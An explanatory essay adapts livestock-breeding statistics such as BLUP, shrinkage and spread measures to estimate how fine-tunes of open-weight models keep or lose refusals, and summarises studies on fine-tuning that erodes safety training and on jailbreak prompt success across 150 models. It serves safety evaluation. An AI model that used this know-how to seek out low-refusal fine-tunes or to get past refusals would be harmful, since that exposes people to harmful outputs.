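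Robinson (1991), in *That BLUP Is a Good Thing*, applies the same reasoning to intelligence tests. Suppose true IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and someone scores 130. If the test's error has a standard deviation of 10, the best estimate of the person's IQ is 120.8. With a standard deviation of 5, the estimate is 127. Robinson reports that the animal breeder Charles Henderson said working through this kind of example was crucial to the method he developed in 1949.

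The new ranking of Oak and Pine is uncertain. The course notes *Prediction Of Breeding Values* give the standard error of such an estimate as the standard deviation of true effects multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. That is 2.8 points for Oak and 1.8 for Pine, both larger than the 1.4-point gap between their estimates. If the true effects follow a bell curve, Pine has about a two in three chance of being the better parent. Pine is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who has to decide today, but if there is time to wait, making more fine-tunes of Oak would reduce the uncertainty.

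The order also depends on *k*. Oak would rank higher if *k* were below about 1.45, but the variance between parents would then have to be at least 44 instead of 16. If parents differed that much, a good average from four fine-tunes would be fairly strong evidence that the parent is good.

Shrinkage is unfair to parents that really are exceptional. Garrick and colleagues note that it tends to underrate superior animals and overrate inferior ones. Yet Van der Werf states that the estimate for the top-ranked animal is as likely to rise as to fall when more records arrive. These statements are compatible because the first starts from the true effect and the second from the estimate. Parents whose true effect is +10 will get estimates that are too low on average, while parents whose estimate is +5 will have true effects that average +5. An evaluator knows only the estimate, so the second statement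 is the one that applies in practice.

For safety scores, the complaint is stronger when a parent scores below average. A parent whose four fine-tunes refuse 10 points less than average gets an estimate of −5, only half the observed gap, with a 95% interval of about −10.5 to +0.5. Someone deciding whether to release such a model should look at the lower end of that interval as well as the estimate, because overrating a weak parent may do more harm than underrating a strong one.

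The same scale can show when a progeny test is worth running. A parent's own score before fine-tuning also has a reliability as a guide to its parent effect, equal to the squared correlation between the two across many parents. When *k* is 4, it takes four fine-tunes to give a better guide than the parent's own score if that correlation is 0.7, and eighteen if it is 0.9.

### Many recipes or many seeds

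An evaluator who can afford twelve fine-tunes per parent could make one with each of twelve recipes, or use three recipes and train each with four seeds. To compare the designs, split the variance of 64 within families into 40 for interaction, 20 for seed and 4 for measurement error. Each part shrinks only when the evaluator averages over more independent draws of it. The interaction variance is divided by the number of recipes, and the other two by the number of fine-tunes:

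error variance = 40 / recipes + 24 / fine-tunes

With twelve recipes this is 3.3 + 2 = 5.3. With three recipes it is 13.3 + 2 = 15.3, nearly three times as large for the same number of training runs. The last column of the table gives the reliability when the variance between parents is 16.

| Recipes | Seeds per recipe | Error variance of the family average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 5.3 | 0.75 |
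| 6 | 2 | 8.7 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 15.3 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 12 | 42.0 | 0.28 |

Adding seeds can't make the three-recipe design reliable. Even with a thousand seeds per recipe, the interaction would leave an error variance of 13.3 and a reliability of about 0.55. Four seeds with one recipe give about as much information as 1.4 fine-tunes with different recipes, and adding more seeds can't raise that figure above 1.6.

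Dairy breeders have the same trouble with daughters in a single herd, since a bull's daughters may do unusually well under one farmer's management. *Derivation, Calculation, and Use of National Animal Model Information* (VanRaden and Wiggans, 1991) describes how the USDA allowed for this in its national evaluations. The USDA measured information in daughter equivalents, each equal to the information from one standard daughter, and counted *d* such daughters in the same herd as 1/(0.16 + 0.84/*d*) equivalents. Ten daughters in one herd counted as 4.1 and a hundred as 5.9, while a hundred daughters in a hundred herds counted as 100. The USDA calculated reliability as DE/(DE + 14), where DE is the number of daughter equivalents. The constant was 14 rather than 15 because the evaluation also adjusted for the merit of the daughters' mothers, which removed some of the variation within each family.

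A second seed can still be useful, because with one seed per recipe the evaluator can't tell interaction from seed noise. The reliability formula needs only their total, but knowing the split helps in planning the next panel. Another training run may also take less effort than finding and cleaning a new dataset. Under the variances above, if preparing a recipe costs as much as ten runs and there is only one parent to test, two or three seeds per recipe give the most precision for the money. With ten parents, the preparation cost is spread over all of them, and one seed per recipe is best.

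With downloaded fine-tunes, the recipe effects stay in the scores and add noise. If those effects had a variance of 60, the variance within families would rise from 64 to 124 and *k* from 4 to 7.75. Pine's sixteen fine-tunes would then have a reliability of 0.67 instead of 0.8, and Pine would need thirty-one to get back to 0.8. These figures hold only if the recipes are a random mixture in every family. If the recipes systematically favor one parent, adding more fine-tunes makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

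### Estimating the variances

The evaluator has to estimate the variances from the scores, which is simple for a full panel with one seed. The evaluator subtracts each parent's average and each recipe's average from the scores and adds back the overall mean. The variance of what remains, after a small correction for having estimated the averages from the same scores, estimates the variance within families. The evaluator then calculates the variance of the parents' averages and subtracts the part due to chance. With twelve recipes and a variance of 64 within families, chance contributes 64/12, or 5.3. If the parents' averages have a variance of 21.3, the estimated variance between parents is 16.

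Sometimes the subtraction gives a negative number, and Robinson notes that the variance is then usually set to zero. Every parent then gets the same estimate, which is reasonable when the parents differ by less than luck alone would produce. If some fine-tunes are missing, Robinson recommends restricted maximum likelihood, which allows for the uncertainty in the recipe averages when estimating the variances.

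With only three parents, even perfectly measured family averages give a poor estimate of the variance between parents. If the true value is 16, the estimate will often be anywhere from below 1 to nearly 60. With ten parents, the range is about 5 to 34. An evaluator comparing three models would do better to take the variances from an earlier, larger panel of similar parents and recipes, if there is one, and to check whether the ranking changes when *k* is halved or doubled. Robinson points out that the usual standard errors treat the variances as known, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. He says people sometimes ignore this in practice.

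### Best linear unbiased prediction

The weight *n*/(*n* + *k*) assumes that the parents are unrelated and the recipe averages are known. Best linear unbiased prediction, which breeders call BLUP, drops both assumptions. Henderson published its equations in 1950. As far as Robinson knows, the economist Arthur Goldberger was the first to use the full name, in 1962, and Henderson began using the acronym in 1973.

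Best linear unbiased prediction is linear because the estimate is a weighted sum of the scores. It is unbiased in the sense that the estimate's average over the whole population of parents equals the average true effect, though, as with IQ, it is biased for any particular parent. It is best because it has the smallest mean squared error of all linear unbiased estimates. "Prediction" is the customary word for estimating a random effect, a quantity treated as a draw from a population with some variance. Parent effects are random in this sense, while recipe effects can be fixed, meaning that the model assumes nothing about how they vary.

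In matrix form, the model for the whole list of scores *y* is

*y* = *Xb* + *Zu* + *e*

where *b* holds the recipe averages, *u* the parent effects and *e* everything else. The table *X* records which recipe produced each fine-tune, and *Z* records which parent. Henderson's equations find *b* and *u* together:

*X*′*R*⁻¹*X* *b* + *X*′*R*⁻¹*Z* *u* = *X*′*R*⁻¹*y*

*Z*′*R*⁻¹*X* *b* + (*Z*′*R*⁻¹*Z* + *G*⁻¹) *u* = *Z*′*R*⁻¹*y*

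*R* is the covariance matrix of *e*, and *G* is the covariance matrix of the parent effects. Without *G*⁻¹, the equations reduce to least squares, which does not shrink the estimates. For Oak, with the recipe averages known, the second equation becomes (4/64 + 1/16) × *u* = 4 × 10/64, which gives *u* = 5, as before. *R* can also account for the interaction shared by two seeds of the same recipe and parent.

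Robinson's small dairy example shows how the equations handle uneven data from three herds and four bulls. Every daughter of bull D gives 100 units of milk, and every daughter of bulls A, B and C gives 110. Ordinary least squares estimates A, B and C as equal, each 10 units above D. With the variance between bulls set at a tenth of the variance within a bull's family, BLUP gives A +0.40, B +0.52, C +0.76 and D −1.67. C ranks above A and B because he has two daughters and they have one each. B ranks slightly above A because his daughter shares a herd with two of D's daughters, while A's daughter shares a herd with only one.

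The estimates are tiny because it is hard to distinguish the bulls' effects from the herds' effects with only nine records. The reliability for bull D, which has five daughters, is only about 0.17, calculated from the error variances that Robinson reports. The simple formula gives 0.33, but it assumes that breeders already know the herd averages. An evaluator who downloads fine-tunes from a few parents will lose precision for the same reason.

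The model accounts for relationships between parents through *G*. In the matrix that breeders use, *Prediction Of Breeding Values* gives half-siblings a relationship of 1/4 and full siblings 1/2, so records on one animal help to estimate its relatives. AI parents also have relatives, such as two versions of a release that a developer trained from the same raw model. Suppose Elm 1 and Elm 2 are such a pair, and their parent effects have a correlation of 0.5. Elm 1 has 12 fine-tunes that average +8, so its estimate is +6. Elm 2 has no fine-tunes yet, so its estimate is half of that, +3. If the evaluator then makes 4 fine-tunes of Elm 2 and they average 0, its estimate falls only to +1.7, because the evidence from Elm 1 still counts. Elm 1's estimate falls from +6 to +5.8.

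Relatives can't fully replace a parent's own fine-tunes. In Van der Werf's figures, records on a thousand half-siblings give an accuracy of at most 0.5, which is a reliability of 0.25, while a thousand offspring give 0.98 or more. Likewise, no amount of testing Elm 1 would raise the reliability for Elm 2 above 0.25. Cattle breeders can also get the relationship between two half-sisters from a pedigree, but no rule fixes the correlation between two versions of a model, so the evaluator has to estimate it from other pairs of related parents. If the estimate is too high, a new version will look like its predecessor even when the developer has changed its safety training.

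The equations also help when the evaluator tests parents in stages. Robinson describes fifty cows that average 100 kilograms of butterfat in their first year of milking. The forty that survive to a second year averaged 110 in their first year and average 140 in their second. Subtracting 100 from 140 overestimates the gain between years at 40, because the survivors were better cows. If we subtract the survivors' own first-year average instead, we get 30, which is too low because they had also been lucky that year. If the correlation between the two years is one half, BLUP gives 35. An evaluator who runs a low-compute recipe on fifty parents and a second recipe on only the best forty should therefore keep all fifty first-round scores in the analysis, because the rejected parents' scores are needed to correct for the selection.

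The equations don't determine which parents belong in the same population, so the analyst has to decide. Robinson thinks it makes sense to pool estimates only when the quantities plausibly come from one distribution, and he endorses another statistician's remark that data on butterflies in Brazil can't improve estimates about ball bearings in Birmingham. Raw pretrained and instruction-trained parents, which need separate panels anyway, should also have separate means, because shrinking both kinds toward a common mean would bias the estimates upward for one and downward for the other.

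### Refusal is a yes-or-no trait

A cow's milk yield is a quantity, but a model either refuses a prompt or doesn't, so the method uses each fine-tune's refusal rate. If a fine-tune has the same probability *p* of refusing each of *N* prompts, the variance of its measured rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. With an 80% refusal rate and 400 prompts, this is 4 squared percentage points, the measurement error variance in the design example. When every fine-tune answers the same prompts, the noise is somewhat smaller than the formula gives, because models refuse some prompts more often than others.

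Longer tests soon stop helping much. With twelve recipes, going from 400 prompts to 1,600 cuts the error variance of the family average only from 5.3 to 5.1, while adding a thirteenth recipe instead cuts it to 4.9.

Rates near 0% or 100% cause more trouble, because the effects that make up a score no longer add together. A recipe that raises refusal by 7 points for the average parent can't do that for a parent whose fine-tunes already refuse 97% of the time. The variance of the measurement error also shrinks, from 4 at an 80% refusal rate to about 0.5 at 98%, so a single value can't describe every fine-tune. Sheep breeders have the same problem with lamb deaths, and some use threshold models, which assume that each animal has an unseen continuous score and that the outcome changes when the score crosses a certain point.

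The simplest remedy is to use the logarithm of the odds of refusal, where the odds are the number of refusals divided by the number of non-refusals. On that scale, a rise from 95% to 97% is slightly larger than a rise from 60% to 70%, which makes sense because the first cuts the number of harmful requests that get through by 40%. A fine-tune that refuses everything has infinite odds, so the evaluator has to either add 0.5 to each fine-tune's counts of refusals and non-refusals, or fit a statistical model directly to whether each response was a refusal.

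Log odds are a good scale for separating a parent's effect from the effect of the fine-tuning recipe, but a bad one for reporting how often its descendants refuse. Suppose a parent has two fine-tunes, and one refuses 99% of harmful requests while the other refuses 50%. Averaging their log odds and converting back gives 91%, but if both receive the same number of harmful requests, they refuse only 74.5% overall. An evaluator who wants to know how many harmful replies a parent's descendants will produce should convert each fine-tune's score back to a percentage before averaging.

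## Measuring the spread within a family

A parent effect describes the average of a family, but two families with the same average can carry different risks. Suppose every fine-tune of one parent refuses 70% of harmful requests, while half of another parent's fine-tunes refuse 95% and the other half 45%. Both families average 70%, but someone who picks a fine-tune of the second parent at random has an even chance of getting a model that complies with most harmful requests.

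The average is a better summary of capability than of safety, because developers notice when a fine-tune is bad at the job they trained it for, and they can train another. They are less likely to check whether it still refuses. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most well-intentioned developers don't know that fine-tuning may have made their model less safe. Developers are therefore likely to deploy even the least safe members of a family, and someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse can also look for one.

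### Four measures and two parents

An evaluator can describe the spread of a family in several ways:

- The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives the typical distance of a fine-tune from the family average. If the scores follow a normal curve, about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average and 95% within two.
- A lower quantile is the score that a chosen small share of the family falls below. If the 5% quantile is 54, one fine-tune in twenty refuses less than 54% of harmful requests.
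- The chance of falling below a threshold starts from a score, such as 50%, and gives the share of the family below it.
- The expected worst of *n* is the average lowest score in a group of *n* fine-tunes, if the evaluator could draw such groups again and again. It falls as *n* grows, so a popular parent will usually have a worse worst descendant than an obscure one.

In an invented example, parent A's fine-tunes have a mean refusal rate of 70% and a standard deviation of 4 points, while parent B's have a mean of 74% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The table uses a normal distribution for each family's refusal rates.

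| | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 74 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 12 |
| 5% quantile | 63.4 | 54.3 |
| Share below 60 | 0.6% | 12% |
| Share below 50 | 3 in 10 million | 2.3% |
| Expected worst of 10 | 63.8 | 55.5 |
| Expected worst of 100 | 60.0 | 43.9 |

Parent B's fine-tunes score 74 on average and parent A's score 70, but the standard deviation is 12 for B and 4 for A. If the scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% of B's fine-tunes will score below 50, which is two standard deviations below B's mean and five below A's. The lowest of 100 fine-tunes is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, which is 10 points for A and 30 for B. Even with two fine-tunes from each parent, A has a slightly better expected worst score, 67.7 against 67.2.

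The choice of threshold decides which parent looks safer. In each family, 31% of the models refuse less than 68% of harmful requests. At any lower threshold A has the lower failure rate, and at any higher one B does. The evaluator should therefore set the threshold before seeing any scores, based on what would be unacceptable in use.

Plant breeders use the threshold calculation in reverse to find how many offspring they need. For each cross in a banana breeding program, *Combining ability of banana triploid hybrid progenitors and genomic prediction* calculates the smallest number of offspring needed for a 90% chance that at least one is beyond a target. If the target is a refusal rate below 50%, this takes about 100 fine-tunes of B or about 8 million of A. Popular parents have hundreds of fine-tunes, so a popular parent like B would almost certainly have some that refuse less than half the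 time.

### The shape of the tail

The normal curve is only an approximation, since it gives 1.5% of B's fine-tunes an impossible refusal rate above 100%. If we assume instead that B's log odds of refusal follow a normal curve, and keep the mean refusal rate at about 74% and the standard deviation at about 12 points, roughly 4% of its fine-tunes fall below 50% rather than 2.3%.

A family can also split into two groups. Suppose 95% of a parent's fine-tunes cluster around 77, and the other 5% have lost most of their refusals and cluster around 25, with a standard deviation of about 4 within each group. The family still has a mean of 74 and a standard deviation of 12, but now 5% of its members fall below 50, and the expected worst of 100 is about 20 instead of 44.

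The standard deviation can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator should plot the scores and look for separate groups. Counting the fine-tunes that fall below the threshold doesn't require assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. The count is also the same in percentages and log odds, because converting between them keeps the fine-tunes in the same order. But counting requires far more fine-tunes than estimating a standard deviation does.

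### How many fine-tunes a spread needs

If the scores follow a normal curve, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from *n* independent fine-tunes is about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)). The last column of the table gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation when the measured value is 12.

| Fine-tunes | Relative error | True standard deviation, if measured at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 7.2 to 34.5 |
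| 20 | 16% | 9.1 to 17.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 10.0 to 15.0 |

Five fine-tunes are enough to estimate a family's average roughly, but they give a poor estimate of its spread. With five from each parent, a standard statistical test would detect the threefold difference in spread between A and B only about 63% of the time, while with twenty from each it would almost always detect it. Dairy breeders seldom have this problem. The German Holstein bulls mentioned earlier have an average of 937 daughters each, enough to estimate spread with a relative error of about 2%.

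Direct counts of rare failures are much less informative. There is a 63% chance that none of twenty fine-tunes of B fall below 50, and an evaluator who finds none can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a true share above about 14%. To show by counting alone that fewer than 2% of a family fall below a threshold, with the same confidence, the evaluator needs 149 fine-tunes with no failures among them. Most evaluators will have to estimate a standard deviation and assume a curve, and they should report results for more than one curve.

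These numbers apply to independent fine-tunes, and several seeds of one recipe are not independent. With the variances from the earlier examples (60 for recipes, 40 for interaction and 20 for seeds), twenty fine-tunes made from four recipes with five seeds each give a standard deviation about as precise as five fine-tunes that each use a different recipe.

An evaluator measuring the spread has to keep the recipe effects in the scores. These effects cancel when comparing the average scores of two parents on the same panel, but a person who uses a role-play fine-tune gets only the refusals that remain after the role-play training. With the same variances, the standard deviation across a family is √(60 + 40 + 20), or 11 points. Removing the recipe effects first would reduce it to 7.7 points and make the family look safer than it is. The spread therefore depends on the panel even more than the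 average does, and adding a few recipes that conflict with safety training can widen it a lot.

### Subtracting measurement noise

Some of the measured spread is measurement error. On a test of 100 prompts, the measured refusal rate of a fine-tune that refuses 70% of harmful requests has an error variance of 0.7 × 0.3/100, or 21 squared percentage points. Variances add, so A's family, with a true variance of 16, would have a measured variance of about 37, which raises its standard deviation from 4 to 6.1. B's standard deviation would rise only from 12 to 12.7. A short test therefore inflates the spread of a steady parent's family much more than that of an erratic one. In this example, B's spread is three times as large as A's but looks only twice as large.

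To remove the noise, the evaluator calculates *p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1) for each fine-tune, where *p* is its refusal rate and *N* is the number of prompts. The average of these values is the noise variance, which the evaluator subtracts from the variance of the scores to get the true variance. For A, that is 37 − 21 = 16. If the result is negative, the test had too few prompts to show any real spread.

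This formula slightly overstates the noise when every fine-tune answers the same prompts, for the reason given earlier. An evaluator can avoid this error by splitting the prompts into two random halves and scoring every fine-tune on each half. The covariance of the two sets of scores, which measures how much they rise and fall together, estimates the true variance because the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other.

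Correcting the standard deviation doesn't correct the lowest score. On a 100-prompt test, the lowest measured score among A's 100 fine-tunes would average about 55, although the lowest true score is about 60, because the fine-tune at the bottom is usually there partly through bad luck. The simplest solution is to retest the bottom few on new prompts. Shrinking each score toward the family average also works, but it will hide a real collapse if the family has split into two groups.

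### Spread from the seed

Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, measured how much of the spread comes from sources that a developer would normally ignore. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used versions without safety-related questions and cut Alpaca to Dolly's size, 14,624 examples. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each one. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

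Two parents, two datasets, five seeds and five epochs give 100 checkpoints. The paper reports 150, and the other 50 appear to come from another experiment in which Llama was trained on its own answers to the same questions. The researchers tested the checkpoints on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, ten in each of 44 categories. Another model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request, and the harmfulness score was the share of requests fulfilled.

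Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful for every combination of parent and dataset. Harmfulness varied most between seeds for Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. That means the model declined about 27% of the requests with one seed and about 18% with another.

The seed may not account for all 9 points. Fraser and colleagues tested every model at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. They attribute all the variation between runs at a temperature of 0 to the seed. At 0.7, the randomness of the replies adds to the variation, and they give the 0.73 to 0.82 range when discussing results at that temperature. As a rough estimate, a range of 9 points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9. The noise of a 440-prompt test at this score is about 2 points, which leaves about 3.3 for the seed. This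 is an upper figure because it comes from the most extreme case in the study, but it is nearly as large as the spread of the invented parent A, whose fine-tunes also differ in their recipes.

They also tested individual models five times each at a temperature of 0.7. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more between repeats than the originals' did. An evaluator who measures noise only on the parent may therefore subtract too little from the family's variance.

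The Llama fine-tunes were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher using only one seed might have found the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference for Mistral.

The study can't estimate the spread across recipes, which may well be larger, because it used only two similar datasets. A standard deviation calculated from two values has a relative error of about 70%. The experiment with Llama's own answers suggests that the data matter more than the training process, because the models trained on them ended up only slightly more harmful than the original.

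It is also unclear whether the study's parent models were raw or instruction-tuned. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but it links to releases without "Instruct" in their names, which are normally raw. If the parents were raw, they had little refusal training to lose, and the results would mean something different for a developer releasing a finished assistant.

Replies from a single fine-tune vary too. Asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, the same Llama fine-tune once scolded the user and another time produced racist abuse. When Mistral trained on Dolly fulfilled requests for hate speech, its replies had an average toxicity of around 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some scored very high. A refusal rate counts a feeble insult and a vicious one as the same failure. Fraser and colleagues would like evaluators to grade how harmful each fulfilled request is.

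They recommend several runs for any claim that one model is safer than another. They acknowledge the cost and ask reviewers to consider the trade-off between one run each of five models and five runs of one model. Repeated seeds suit a claim about a particular recipe, but a panel gains more from extra recipes. In mid-2025, OpenAI charged them $17.42 to fine-tune its closed model GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca. At that price, twenty fine-tunes cost about $350 and fifty about $870. Despite the low price, GPT-4o-mini isn't a good substitute for an open-weight parent. Their fine-tunes of it were on average less harmful than the original, probably because OpenAI adds its own safety measures.

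### Breeding for uniformity

Livestock breeders sometimes want offspring that are alike as well as good. Fish farmers earn more when most of their fish are the size customers prefer, and cattle breeders keep birth weight within a range because very heavy calves can be difficult to deliver. To select for uniformity, a breeder needs to know whether animals pass on variability as they pass on milk yield. *Prediction of Breeding Values and Selection Responses With Genetic Heterogeneity* (Mulder, Bijma and Hill, 2007) cites evidence that they do and develops a way to predict breeding values for both the mean of a trait and the part of its variance that comes from the environment. *Selection for uniformity in livestock by exploiting genetic heterogeneity of residual variance* (Mulder, Bijma and Hill, 2008) studies how the response to selection depends on, among other things, the number of offspring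 per sire.

*Genetic parameters for uniformity of harvest weight and body size traits*, a 2016 study of farmed tilapia, reports that few experiments have selected livestock for uniformity, though some have worked. *Genetic heterogeneity of residual variance for growth traits in American angus Cattle* (2026) found that the variability of growth traits was only weakly heritable but that breeders could still reduce it.

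*Selection for environmental variance of litter size in rabbits* describes a Spanish experiment in which breeders developed two lines from the same stock over ten generations, one selected for steady litter sizes and the other for variable ones. They calculated the variance in litter size for each doe, using an average of 4.5 litters per doe, after correcting for season and whether she was nursing. Their measure is therefore more like the variation across repeated runs of one fine-tuning recipe than the spread among a bull's daughters.

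*Identification of functional mutations associated with environmental variance of litter size* reports the results after two more generations. Litters in the original stock averaged 8.72 with a standard deviation of 3.05, and litters in the steady line averaged 7.71 with a standard deviation of 2.38. The variable line had almost the same standard deviation as the original stock, 3.06, but its average had fallen to 6.51.

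The steady line had become more uniform, but its smallest litters were no larger. Assuming normal distributions, one litter in ten had fewer than about 4.8 young in the original stock and fewer than about 4.7 in the steady line, because the lower average cancelled the benefit of the smaller spread. The animals lived at different times, so the comparison is only approximate. For AI models, it is a reason to judge parents by a lower quantile of their fine-tunes' scores and not to reward a small standard deviation alone, since a parent whose fine-tunes all refuse only 20% of harmful requests would also have a small standard deviation.

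### Usefulness in plant breeding

Plant breeders often prefer a variable family to a uniform one, because they can grow many offspring from one cross and keep only the best. Schnell and Utz (1975), in *F1-Leistung und Elternwahl in der Züchtung von Selbstbefruchtern*, a German paper on self-pollinating crops, defined the usefulness (*Brauchbarkeit*) of a cross as the expected performance of the best line that a breeder can select from it with a given method and effort. Usefulness exceeds the average of the lines by an amount that grows with the number of lines tested, their genetic variance, and how reliably the trials identify the good ones.

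Later papers turn this into a formula, which Wang, Feldmann and Runcie (2024), in *Why usefulness is rarely useful*, write as

usefulness = μ + *i*σ

where μ is the mean of the family, σ is its standard deviation and *i* is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the selected offspring exceed the family mean. If the breeder keeps the best 20%, *i* is 1.40, and for the best 1% it is 2.67.

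A safety evaluator can use the same formula with a minus sign to get the average of the worst members instead of the best. The worst 20% of family A average 70 − 1.40 × 4, or 64.4, and the worst 20% of family B average 57.2. The worst 1% average 59.3 in A and 42.0 in B.

The right sign depends on who chooses among the fine-tunes. A company that trains ten fine-tunes, tests their refusals and deploys only the best is in the plant breeder's position. It should prefer B, whose best of ten would refuse about 92% of harmful requests, compared with about 76% for A's. A developer that publishes the weights can't control which fine-tunes people use, so it should look at the lower tail, which can make the same family a risky release.

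Plant breeders disagree about how much the spread adds in practice. *Genetic gain increases by applying the usefulness criterion with improved variance prediction* (2017) reports simulations that kept the best 1% of each family. Selecting crosses by usefulness gained 0.14 genetic standard deviations more than selecting them by predicted mean. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit was small in most cases. In their simulated crosses between 1,007 real strawberry genotypes, predicted family means had correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 with the true values, but predicted standard deviations had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.8. Even perfect predictions of spread would have helped little in most of their simulations, because families differed much more in their means than in *i*σ, so the two criteria usually ranked crosses alike. Spread mattered more among crosses between parents already selected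 for high means, but it still added little genetic gain.

No one seems to have measured how much spread varies among AI parents, so it's also unclear whether it varies enough to change their ranking. In the previous section's example, the parents' true average effects had a standard deviation of 4 points. For differences in spread to affect the average of the worst 1% as much as those differences in average effect do, the parents' standard deviations would have to vary by about 1.5 points from one parent to another. With twenty fine-tunes per parent and a typical standard deviation of 10, each parent's estimated standard deviation has an error of about 1.6 points. A panel of that size could tell A from B, whose standard deviations differ threefold, but couldn't rank ordinary parents by their spread.

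### Reporting the spread

A useful report of a family's spread would contain:

- the recipes and seeds, with the score of every fine-tune;
- the average and the standard deviation, before and after the subtraction of measurement noise, with an interval for the standard deviation;
- a lower quantile and the share of fine-tunes below a threshold that the evaluator fixed in advance, with the curve used to calculate them;
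- the lowest score, the recipe that produced it, and the result of a retest on fresh prompts;
- the parent's own score on the same test, with the prompts, judge and temperature.

If the fine-tunes differ only in their seeds, the report should say so, because a reader may otherwise mistake the result for the spread across uses.

Developers now publish very little of this information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% of the models had what the paper calls safety-specific fields. That figure may be too high, because the paper identified safety content by keyword, and its list includes ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "availability". Many of the safety sections gave only general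 warnings that a model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests, the failures that the developers observed, or the conditions under which safety gets worse.

Chae and colleagues find two more gaps that affect derivatives. Many model cards don't disclose which other models shaped a model's behavior, for example by generating its training data, so a downstream developer can't tell where the model's refusals come from. Safety documentation also gets separated from a model as people fine-tune and redistribute it, and a card copied from the parent may describe behavior that the fine-tune no longer has.

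One proposed template for safety cards includes a notice that the safety results apply only to one release and don't automatically transfer to derivatives. Developers of derivatives are supposed to repeat the safety evaluation after any fine-tuning, at least as a spot check of the most important scenarios, and replace the old card. This would help the users of a particular fine-tune. The parent's developer is also supposed to report whether fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards and how much effort that takes, but the template has no field for the range of results that ordinary fine-tuning produces. A developer choosing between parents A and B would find each parent's refusal rate on its card, but wouldn't learn that B's fine-tunes vary three times as much.

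## How much of the difference between fine-tunes comes from the parent

The examples so far used invented variances within families and between parents to work out how many fine-tunes an evaluator needs. Several experiments have measured these variances or something close to them. Their results differ widely, mostly because the researchers varied different things.

### 150 models from 75 parents

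Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started from 75 raw pretrained models with one billion weights each, taken from DataDecide, a public collection for comparing pretraining data. Its makers prepared 25 data mixes that differ in their text sources and filtering, and trained three models on each. Those three differ only in their seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text.

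Chang and colleagues gave all 75 parent models the same post-training, meaning all training after pretraining. The first stage used examples of requests and good replies, including safety data, and the second used pairs of better and worse replies. They fine-tuned each parent twice, using a different seed to change the order of the examples, which produced 150 fine-tuned models.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals, 20 times each. Another model, WildGuard, judged whether each reply was a refusal. A model's score is the share of its replies that were not refusals, so a lower score is better. After a correction for WildGuard's mistakes, the scores averaged 27.8% and ranged from 21.1% to 36.3%.

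### How often a model fails to refuse

Chang and colleagues split the variance of these scores into three parts:

| Source of the difference | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data mix | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run within a data mix | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The first two rows both belong to the parent, which therefore accounts for 81% of the variance. The intervals are too wide to show whether the data mix or the particular run matters more, but the parent's total is better established. The three shares add up to 100%, so the seed's interval of 11% to 37% gives the parent an interval of 63% to 89%.

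A researcher who wants to know which data produce safer models needs to separate the effect of the data mix from the effect of the pretraining run. Someone choosing between two released models doesn't, because only one run of each is available to fine-tune. If the researcher trains and tests one model per mix, then in 23.4% of comparisons the two mixes will rank in the opposite order from the one given by all six models of each mix. A single model estimates its mix's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation of the mixes' averages. Using three pretraining runs per mix cuts the error to 1.99 points.

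The same figures give a rough value for the correlation between related parents, which is required for best linear unbiased prediction and had to be made up earlier. Two parents pretrained on the same data with different seeds share the 49 points of variance from the data mix but not the 32 from the run, so their parent effects should have a correlation of about 49/81, or 0.6. Testing the fine-tunes of one such parent would help an evaluator predict the other's parent effect, but the reliability could not exceed about 0.37, however many fine-tunes were tested. Given the intervals in the table, the true correlation could be well above or below 0.6.

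On the scale of WildGuard's uncorrected scores, the variance between parents is about 20 squared percentage points, close to the invented 16 of the earlier examples. The variance between seeds is about 4, well below the invented 20. The seed in this experiment controlled only the order of the training examples, and it had a larger effect on some tests than on others. In a side check on a different parent, three seeds for the last training stage gave refusal rates that differed by 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the source of the prompts.

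### Which prompts succeed

Two models can have the same overall failure rate but fail on different prompts. To compare where models fail, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of models' failure rates across prompts. Each rate was estimated from only twenty replies, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1 because of sampling noise. They estimated this noise by comparing each model's odd-numbered replies with its even-numbered ones, and corrected the correlations for it.

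| | Same parent, different post-training seed | Same data mix, different parent | Different data mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of failure rates across prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| A prompt that succeeds at least nine times in ten on one model does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| A lead of 10 to 20 points for one jailbreak method over another is reversed on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

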